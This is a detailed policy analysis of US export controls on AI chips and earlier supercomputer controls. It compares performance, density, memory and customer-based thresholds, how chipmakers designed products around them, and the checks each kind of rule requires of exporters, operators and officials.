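Density is useful because it stays the same when a company cuts a design into smaller pieces. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimeters:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Suppose a company divided the H100 into four small chips, each with a quarter of the processing power and a quarter of the area. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and the four together could do roughly the work of one H100. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so paragraph a would cover it.

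A company could get under the threshold by dividing the H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP of only 1,583. But it would have to sell the pieces on separate circuit boards, because makers must add up the TPP of all the chips on one board, according to CSET. Ten boards, each with its own memory and power supply, would be a clumsy substitute for an H100.

BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 without using density, but then it would have covered old datacenter chips that BIS didn't want to control. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 but a density of only about 2.5, so it falls outside every row of the table.

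### The H20

Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would "control it the very next day." BIS had taken about a year to control the A800 and H800, and NVIDIA soon had a replacement, the H20.

The H20 fits into the gap that BIS had left for chips like the V100. Its TPP is 2,368, and it is about the same size as an H100:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

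A TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put the H20 in paragraph b. NVIDIA stayed under both limits by using a large modern chip and disabling most of its computing power. The thresholds didn't cover memory or links, so NVIDIA could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and restore the links to full speed.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links, GB per second | Memory speed, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
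| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 300 | 900 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 300 or 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

(CSIS gives the H800's link speed as 300, and DeepSeek gives it as 400.)

By TPP, it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. But its faster memory makes the H20 better at generating text for one user. With the 35-gigabyte model that fits on a converted RTX 4090, the H100's rough ceiling is 96 tokens per second, and the H20's is:

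4,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 114 tokens per second

So the best chip that NVIDIA could freely sell in China was about a fifth faster than the H100 at this task. The H100 would be faster when serving many users at once, because a chip then does more calculations each time it reads the model's parameters.

The H20 can also train models. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) notes that the Chinese company Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, one of the best openly available models of late 2024. It concludes that better software can defeat a threshold based on hardware. But most of the techniques it describes, such as using shorter numbers and splitting a model across many chips, work just as well on H100s. They make everyone's training cheaper without closing the gap between a lab with H20s and a lab with H100s. The paper also gives the H20 three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far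 too high if the measure is TPP.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, with a limit that Del Sozzo and colleagues give as two gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory package. The limit applies to memory sold separately but not to memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. This closed the gap for three months, but the letter went to only one company and the published thresholds did not change.

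### The January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule on sales to China is the most developed performance test so far. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed, GB per second | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
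| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. NVIDIA, by contrast, designed the H20 to fit limits already in place.

BIS also seems to have learned from earlier redesigns. A company might try to get under the memory limit by attaching some of the memory through the chip's links. The rule therefore counts any bandwidth to memory as memory bandwidth unless the maker has already counted it as link speed. Applicants must state the link speed, the amount of memory packaged with the chip, and its peak power consumption, although BIS sets no limits on these. They must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

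An outside laboratory has to confirm the figures before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale. It doesn't have to test every chip, but it chooses the sample itself. The testing makes it hard for a seller to misstate a chip's performance. It is less useful against a chip that the buyer can speed up later, unless the laboratory also checks whether the limits are built into the hardware.

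BIS also caps the total TPP of each product that can go to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received since the product's launch. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, for example, up to 300,000 could go to China and Macau. Because each product has its own cap, there is no overall limit for China. The cap also depends on American sales of that model, not on how much computing power a Chinese lab would need for a dangerous project. The applicant must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.

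The remaining conditions are about who uses the chips. Military users can't receive them or access them remotely. The Chinese buyer has to describe how it screens its customers, and the applicant has to give BIS a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers that are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips also needs BIS's approval to pass on models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license application. An H200 has the same TPP in a hospital as in a missile laboratory, so BIS had to add rules about users even to its most detailed performance test.

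The easier policy also depends on location, covering only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company can apply to receive H200s in Shanghai and get a case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the conditions will be hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. That applies mainly to the rules about users. Rules based on performance and quantity have an advantage because both can be checked before the chips leave the United States.

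### What has been licensed and shipped

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally keeps its licensing decisions secret. When a commenter asked for more data on the 2022 controls, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the law generally required it to withhold such information, with limited exceptions for Congress. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his authority to publish some of it. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

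If those were all H200s, they would have nearly 18 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country like Poland buy under ordinary licenses through 2027. Each chip was below the January rule's limits.

However, the tables, dated May 11, 2026, mark the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Two months later, the head of BIS told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. By then the main obstacle to deliveries was the Chinese government, which was approving imports case by case and wanted most of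 each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped without saying why. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The article also cites an earlier Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. At the same price, those would cost about $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the reported sales. Some of the chips may belong to other companies, or NVIDIA may not have recorded them as sales yet.

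Because Beijing has held up most of the trade, we still know little about how well the American conditions work. The limits are precise, but they still left officials with plenty of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Versions of a performance-only control

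If BIS dropped every reference to datacenters and kept only a list of countries and restricted customers, it could limit each chip's processing power, links or memory, or the total computing power that each customer receives. The table applies several of these limits to two datacenter chips and two of NVIDIA's 2025 gaming cards. The customer limit uses the 12,000,000 TPP figure from the November 2026 rule.

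| Limit | H100 | H20 | RTX 5090 | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| TPP of 1,600 with density of 5.92 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Links of 600 GB per second | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Memory speed of 4,000 GB per second | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 12,000,000 TPP for each customer | From 758 chips | From 5,068 chips | From 1,790 cards | From 6,073 cards |

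The limit on links works best for these four products, since it catches both datacenter chips and neither gaming card. But manufacturers can easily get around it, as the A800 shows. Software can also hide a chip's real ability to communicate. NVIDIA's drivers stopped RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, but Gupta and colleagues report that a start-up released modified drivers in 2024 that removed the restriction. The cards' physical connections were still far slower than an H100's.

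A limit on memory speed that covers the H20 would still let the H100 through, so BIS would have to combine it with a TPP limit and should require a license for any chip that exceeds either one. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits, so the A800's slower links were enough to exempt it.

Limiting the amount of memory would be a mistake. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory available to its graphics processor, more than six times as much as an H100 has. A limit low enough to cover the H20, which has 96 gigabytes, would also have covered computers for video editors.

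Manufacturers will design new chips to fit under a threshold, so BIS should check which existing chips it catches and also ask whether it could accept large sales of the best chip just below it. For example, a license requirement at a TPP of 4,800 or a memory speed of 4,000 would catch every NVIDIA chip from the A100 to the H20 in the table above. But NVIDIA could respond with a chip that had a TPP of 4,700 and a memory speed of 3,900, which would be twice as powerful as the H20 and nearly as fast at reading its memory.

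### Counting what each customer buys

Of these versions, only a total for each customer limits quantity. A per-chip limit applies the same way whether a company buys one H20 or 100,000. BIS used a per-customer limit for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule.

No household would buy 1,790 RTX 5090s, so the limit would not affect ordinary gamers. But a wholesaler could exceed it with a single order, and BIS would have to either exempt wholesalers or ask shops to record who bought each card. BIS could avoid this by counting only chips above a certain TPP, but a Chinese company could then collect weaker cards without reaching the limit.

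The licensing records show how hard it is to decide who counts as one customer. EconoTimes reports that BIS approved 75,000 NVIDIA chips for a ByteDance company and another 75,000 from AMD for a wholly owned ByteDance subsidiary. Tencent and one of its subsidiaries received the same approvals. So the reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer allowed each corporate group at least 150,000. ByteDance and Tencent weren't hiding these connections, and it would be much harder to count the chips going to a lab that used shell companies.

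### Thresholds get out of date

BIS set the TPP threshold at 4,800 when the H100 was new. That was about 30 percent of the TPP of NVIDIA's best chip at the time, but it is about 8 percent of the GB300's. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of NVIDIA's datacenter chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter over time relative to the best chips.

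It also starts to catch more consumer products. NVIDIA's specifications for the 2025 gaming cards give 4-bit speeds with sparsity:

RTX 5070: 988 ÷ 2 × 4 = 1,976

RTX 5080: 1,801 ÷ 2 × 4 = 3,602

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

The RTX 5090's TPP is 27 percent higher than the RTX 4090's, and it came out a little over two years later. If gaming cards keep improving at that rate, about 11 percent a year, a successor to the RTX 5080 will reach a TPP of 4,800 around the end of 2027, and a successor to the much cheaper RTX 5070 will reach it in about 2033. If gaming cards improved as fast as datacenter chips, a successor to the RTX 5070 would reach it in less than two years.

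The other limits would last longer. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,792 gigabytes per second, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory speed in datacenter chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, a gaming card would reach 4,000 gigabytes per second around the end of 2028 and the January rule's 6,500 in about 2031. The RTX 5090's connection to the rest of the computer carries up to 128 gigabytes per second, and that speed would have to double three times to pass 600.

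BIS could raise the TPP threshold regularly to spare gaming cards. But better software keeps increasing what a buyer can do with a given chip, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The right choice depends on whether BIS wants to preserve a lead over China or prevent particular uses. To preserve a lead, it could set the threshold at a fixed share of the best American chip's TPP. To prevent a use such as designing a weapon, it would need to hold or lower the threshold even after ordinary computers had passed it.

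TPP can also exaggerate progress. The GB300's TPP of 60,000 is based on 4-bit operations, which are mainly useful for running models. At 16 bits, its TPP would be 40,000, the same as for the chips in NVIDIA's previous GB200 system. A manufacturer that speeds up 4-bit arithmetic can therefore push a chip over a threshold without making it better at conventional training.

A single threshold is still much easier to apply than a test of what a datacenter does. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP in a minute, a laboratory can check it, and the result doesn't depend on the buyer's connections. But the rule has already lost some of that simplicity. A commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but promised simpler calculations, and then replaced one pair of limits with the four combinations of TPP and density in entry 3A090.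 Each new limit on links, memory or customers would close a gap but make the rule harder to follow. Small exporters would find this hardest, while NVIDIA can afford the engineers and lawyers it needs to design another chip that stays within the limits, as the H20 did.

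## How did earlier location and performance controls on powerful computers fare?

The United States tried both kinds of control on supercomputers before it tried them on AI chips. From the 1980s to the 2000s, it made some foreign buyers guard each machine and record who used it, and it required licenses for computers above a performance limit. The safeguards seem to have worked fairly well while there were few supercomputers. The performance limits went out of date almost as fast as officials could raise them.

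### Guarding one computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, whose companies made the most powerful computers, agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study partly funded by the US government, describes the early controls as informal. Officials kept an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest machines and worked out the security conditions for each sale with the manufacturer.

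The buyer accepted these conditions in a document called a security safeguard plan. A later standard version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, had these main requirements:

- Site: the buyer had to keep the computer in a secure facility and monitor its security around the clock.
- Staff: security personnel had to approve every user, change passwords often and at unpredictable times, and remove any program that broke the license conditions.
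- Remote logins: nobody could run programs from elsewhere unless BIS had authorized it.
- Records: the buyer had to keep usage logs for at least two years and show them to BIS on request.
- Changes: the buyer needed permission to move the computer, upgrade it or combine it with others to make it faster.
- Inspections: American officials could visit at short notice, read the logs and analyze the programs.

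The plan defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Retrieving stored data or entering a bank transaction into an approved program didn't count. The same distinction would separate a lab that trains its own model on rented H100s from someone who asks a chatbot a question. If the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed remote use, people with full computational access might have to sign an addendum to the plan for each site they worked from, according to the bureau's guidance.

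One of the best-known sales under such conditions was to India's weather service, which wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine after a year of deadlock. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The two governments signed in October 1987, after India gave up its request for a dual-processor Cray XMP-24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India had to accept both the safeguards and a slower, single-processor XMP-14, which the weather center, NCMRWF, says was dedicated on March 25, 1989.

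According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the United States kept the Cray under direct American security until 1994. The restrictions also kept out Indian scientists who had nothing to do with weapons. Goodman and colleagues write that the constraints and the high cost of foreign machines pushed India to build its own from processors it could buy freely. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which could perform 1.5 billion operations per second. It later installed Param computers in Russia, France, Canada and other countries.

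Goodman and colleagues nonetheless call the Cold War controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations", because they knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. That is decent evidence, though they were least likely to know about the most successful smugglers.

### Performance limits and country tiers

In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of machines with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, MTOPS measured a computer's theoretical peak performance, adjusted for the length of the numbers it processed. At 64 bits, an H100 is very roughly 340,000 times as fast as a computer at that limit.

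In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Limit above which exporters needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military ones |
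| 4 | Seven countries, including Iran and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

A company selling a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. In 1997 it emerged that several powerful computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licenses. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over sales to one of the laboratories and paid an $8.5 million fine, according to Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

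Congress responded with a law that took effect on November 18, 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer in the range to a tier 3 country, and other agencies had ten days to object. The law also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived.

GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) counted 938 notices of planned exports in about 13 months. Agencies let 828 of them go ahead and required license applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned the other 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked the sales. Some exporters then switched to computers just below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a license.

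Officials had only ten days to investigate an unfamiliar buyer. A House select committee's *Concerns Over High Performance Computer* quotes a 1998 Defense Department study, which found that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. That assumption would have helped a newly created front company.

### What the visits showed

Commerce sent agents in pairs on trips of two or three weeks, or used its staff at American embassies. They checked the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it. They also asked who had remote access and for what purpose, and looked for signs of military involvement, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial office.

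In the law's first year, they completed visits for just over a quarter of the computers:

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China accounts for most of the gap. It refused visits to the 105 computers that had arrived before it reached an arrangement with Commerce in June 1998. Another 82 weren't covered by the arrangement because they had shipped without a Chinese certificate naming the user, which American rules didn't yet require. Outside China, the agents checked about half of the computers.

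Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits had favorable results. It did not count an unfinished check, which found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The visits could therefore detect diversion, but reporting only the completed ones made the system look more effective than it was.

Even a favorable visit showed little about how the computer was being used. In May 2000 a GAO official told what is now the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion but "do not verify computer end use". An agent could see a computer in a university basement without learning whether it had been used to simulate a missile. The safeguard plans gave inspectors a better chance of discovering misuse because they could read two years of logs, but most of the computers that needed visits had been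 exported without a license. The title of a 2004 GAO report still described the assurance from such visits as "limited".

Commerce complained that the visits took agents away from other investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce had no analysis of when that would happen. But Commerce had a good point, because the law still required a visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, even after the administration raised the civilian licensing limit to 12,300 in July 1999. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials expected American companies to sell single processors above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. Agents would then have had to visit ordinary office machines.

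### Which computers could anyone control?

Goodman and Wolcott spent much of the 1990s on a question that officials had mostly neglected, which was whether a government could control a given computer at all. Their 1995 study argued that export controls made sense only if three conditions held:

1. Some important military problems required powerful computers.
2. Hostile countries had the skill to work on those problems.
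3. The computers had features that made them possible to control.

They judged the third condition by practical features such as size, price, age, the number of machines in use, whether the maker sold through dealers, and how easily the owner could add processors. A company could keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. The companies they asked said tracking became difficult at anywhere from about 200 machines to several thousand. Systems that cost less than half a million dollars had a much larger market because university departments could often buy them without higher approval.

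They concluded that in mid-1995 nobody could effectively control computers below about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected that threshold to reach 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 by 2000. A limit below the threshold would annoy exporters without stopping anyone, and a limit far above it would give up control over useful military applications, some of which required at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Uncontrollable computers were also becoming more powerful each year, while better software reduced the computing power needed for a given problem. They noted that computers powerful enough to design a nuclear weapon that would explode were already impossible to control.

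The administration used the study to justify its 1996 limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study's evidence, but the study's forecasts held up reasonably well. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, said the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past."

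Soon after the Cold War, Goodman and Wolcott also considered remote use. In *High-Performance Computing*, written with Levin and other colleagues, including Russian scientists, they suggested letting Russians use Western supercomputers without exporting the machines. Of the arrangements they compared, a government-run center in the United States or another NATO country carried the least risk of diversion, even if foreigners logged in from abroad, because nobody could take the machine apart or seize it in a crisis. But they warned that operators had trouble telling running applications apart. For example, aircraft and missile designers may both calculate how air flows over a surface.

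### How the limits failed

Officials repeatedly raised the limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. A National Academies panel had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete in *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the year the 195 MTOPS limit began. The table lists this limit and its successors for countries such as Russia and China.

| Date announced or adopted | Limit in MTOPS |
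|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. Anyone planning a weapons program around the 1991 limit could have waited a few years and legally bought a much faster computer.

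Clusters were a harder problem, because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers after the sale. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit for a single computer was 28,000. An Indian facility on the American blacklist was advertising its own clustered system. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not work and none of the three new performance measures being studied would solve the problem.

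Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that nobody could control most clusters, but they found that the slow links between machines made clusters much less useful for problems such as weather prediction, where the processors constantly exchange results. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. GAO's conclusion was somewhat too strong for 2000, because a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS could not do everything that a single computer with the same rating could, although the links and the software were improving quickly.

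On April 24, 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on it in December 2005. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of 64-bit operations per clock cycle by the clock speed and by a weight, then adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers like the Cray, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so in unweighted terms it came to:

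vector processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

other processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

The weights made comparisons between types of computer fairer, but the limit was still a fixed number. A single H100 would exceed it about 27 times over, even with the lower weight.

### How far the comparison holds

AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s in one important way: very few companies can make them. Dozens of companies sold personal computers and workstations, but BIS can reach much of the supply of AI chips through NVIDIA and TSMC.

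Most of Goodman and Wolcott's other tests imply that a single AI chip can't be controlled effectively. It fits in a backpack, costs about $30,000 and reaches its user through server makers and dealers, and chipmakers have delivered the equivalent of millions of H100s. But at that price, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model would cost about $490 million. In 1995 Goodman and Wolcott thought that systems costing more than $10 million were still controllable, partly because there were so few. Watching large purchases and large clusters is therefore more practical, by their tests, than trying to track every chip.

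But ordinary products are again reaching the limits. CSET's *A Growing Yard* reports that a few central processors, the general-purpose chips in servers, already meet the thresholds for AI chips, and predicts that more will. Weapons designers in the 1990s had a fixed problem to solve and could wait for cheaper chips, but a country that wants to train the best model in the world has to keep buying more computing power.

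Remote access has changed the most. Goodman and his Russian colleagues described remote access to supercomputers in Russia as extremely limited, and suggested that Russian researchers could carry data tapes to the West. Chinese engineers similarly carried data to Kuala Lumpur on hard drives in 2025, but they could have done the rest of the work from Beijing.

A safeguard plan could forbid remote logins because the weather service's staff worked on site with the Cray. A cloud provider can't accept that condition because its business depends on remote customers. But as GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out, it can cut off a customer at any time, which the seller of a supercomputer can't do.

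CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the EAR still has a section requiring these plans for certain computer exports. If BIS applied the old standard plan to a large datacenter today, inspectors would have the right to analyze every program on thousands of machines, including many programs encrypted by customers the operator had never met.

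## What must exporters, operators and officials check under each kind of control?

No current chip rule gives American inspectors that much access, but every kind of control requires some checks. The easiest way to compare these checks is to follow one sale.

Suppose that an American server maker sells 2,000 H100s to an operator near Kuala Lumpur for about $60 million. The operator uses half of them to serve Malaysian banks and rents the other half to a company in Singapore whose parent is in Shanghai:

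2,000 × 15,832 ≈ 31.7 million TPP in total

1,000 × 15,832 ≈ 15.8 million TPP for the Singaporean company

### One sale under four rules

Since November 2026 the seller has needed a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the seller knows about the rental, it also needs one because a Chinese-owned customer will get more than 12,000,000 TPP. The table treats each of the four kinds of control as if it were the only rule. The performance-only version requires a license to send any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to any foreign country.

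| | Label-based | Location-based | Facility-based | Performance-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller finds out | Whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for datacenters | Where the buyer will install the chips | Who will use the chips, who owns those customers and how much TPP they will get | The chip's TPP |
| Operator finds out | Nothing | Whether all 2,000 chips are still there | The same as the seller, for as long as it rents out chips | Nothing |
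| BIS finds out | Whether the maker's description is honest | Whether the site is real and the chips stay there | Whether the seller, operator and customers are telling the truth | Whether the stated TPP is right |
| Main documents | Advertisements, data sheets, design files | Shipping papers, building lease, serial numbers | Rental contracts, invoices, company registers, usage logs | Data sheet or laboratory report |
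| How often | Once for each model | At each shipment, then until the chips are scrapped | At each shipment, new contract and change of ownership | Once for each model |
| Proof of a violation | A datacenter advertisement for a chip sold as exempt | One of the servers in a country that BIS didn't approve | More than 12,000,000 TPP for restricted customers, and evidence that the sender or operator knew | A shipping record for a chip above the threshold, with no license |
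| License for the rental | No | No | Yes | No |

The label is easy to check for an H100. If the seller shipped gaming cards instead, BIS might need the maker's internal documents to challenge the exemption, but it still wouldn't need information about the operator.

Under the location-based control, the seller can check whether the building has enough power for the order. The chips alone can draw 1.4 megawatts, so a buyer whose lease provides 500 kilowatts can't run them all there. Finding one of the servers in Shenzhen later would prove that someone had moved it without permission, while an empty space in the rack would show only that a server was missing.

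The hardest check under the facility-based control is tracing who owns the customer. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace their buyers' ultimate owners. Singapore's company register would show the customer's immediate shareholders. If the only shareholder were a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the operator would have to ask the customer who ultimately owned it, because Singapore lets only public agencies search its register of controllers.

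Under the performance-only control, BIS would receive an application for this sale even if the operator served only Malaysian banks. The TPP wouldn't help officials decide whether to approve it. If they asked who would rent the chips, they would still be asking about the datacenter.

### What a company has to know

The facility-based control depends on what the EAR call "knowledge". A company has knowledge of a fact if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or is aware that the fact is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

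Morrison Foerster notes that whether a sender needs a license under section 744.24 depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If the seller ships in January, when the operator has no foreign customers, and the operator signs the Singaporean company in June, the seller hasn't violated the section. The operator needs a license before it starts the service, because renting the chips to that company changes their use. But if a salesman wrote in a December email that the operator was "expanding for a client in Shanghai", the seller probably knew enough to need a license itself.

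The location-based control doesn't require any of this. A seller that ships to Malaysia without a license has broken the rule regardless of what it knew, and BIS can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. That makes the rule easier to enforce and harder on careless exporters. Under the facility-based control, a company has a good defense if a customer skillfully deceived it. This is fair to the company, but the customer has still completed the training run.

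BIS publishes a list of warning signs, called red flags, that a transaction may be illegal. They include:

- The buyer won't say how it will use the product.
- The product doesn't suit the buyer's business.
- The buyer offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance.
- The buyer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others.

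The list of warning signs keeps growing. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports eight additions in December 2024. In May 2025, BIS issued separate guidance on AI chips. It warns about buyers that had never received advanced chips before October 2022 and datacenters that can't confirm they have enough power, cooling and space. The second sign fits prosecutors' account of the buyer in the Supermicro case.

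BIS also included a red flag for cloud providers, number 28, in its *AI Diffusion Rule*. It covered providers that helped companies from most countries train certain advanced models. The red flag relied on a control list entry for the models' parameters, and BIS removed that entry in November 2026.

A seller that sees a red flag has to investigate it before going ahead. If there isn't one, BIS's general guidance lets the seller rely on what the customer says. The November rule seems stricter, since BIS requires datacenters, foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. The operator near Kuala Lumpur should therefore ask who owns the company in Singapore even if nothing looks suspicious.

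### One measurement or years of watching

A chip's TPP depends on its circuits and clock speed, so a laboratory can measure it before shipment, as the January 2026 rule on sales to China requires. An H100's TPP will stay at 15,832 for the life of the chip unless someone later unlocks extra performance.

The facts about customers can change every week. If the Singaporean company rents 700 chips in March, it gets about 11.1 million TPP, and the operator doesn't need a license under section 744.24. If the company rents 1,000 in April, the operator needs one. The operator could also go over the limit by adding a second Chinese-owned customer with 60 chips. Even without a new contract, a Malaysian customer could become restricted because a company in Shanghai bought its parent.

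An operator that reviewed the ownership of 40 business customers every quarter would make 800 reviews during a five-year contract. It can automate adding up TPP, but not judging whether a holding company is being used to hide someone. The seller and BIS also need to know who the customers are, so several people check the same fact.

### Screening cloud customers

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making all American cloud providers identify their foreign customers through programs similar to those banks use. A provider would have collected a customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and then verified the customer's identity. The proposal would have covered datacenters in Virginia, which section 744.24 doesn't cover.

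The Remote Access Security Act could lead to similar duties. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, expects that providers will need to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* advises cloud customers to prepare as well.

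The cost of screening depends mostly on how many customers a provider has. If the operator near Kuala Lumpur pays $800 for each of its 160 ownership reviews a year, it spends $128,000. At $2 per chip per hour, its 2,000 H100s can earn about $35 million a year, so screening costs about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

Suppose a web host has 50,000 customers who each pay $20 a month. Ten minutes of work on each customer, at $30 an hour, would cost $250,000, or about 2 percent of the host's annual revenue. The host may not own any AI chips. This helps explain why small companies took an interest in the 2024 proposal, which applied to cloud services in general. i2Coalition, a trade group that filed about 40 pages in response, says in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized.

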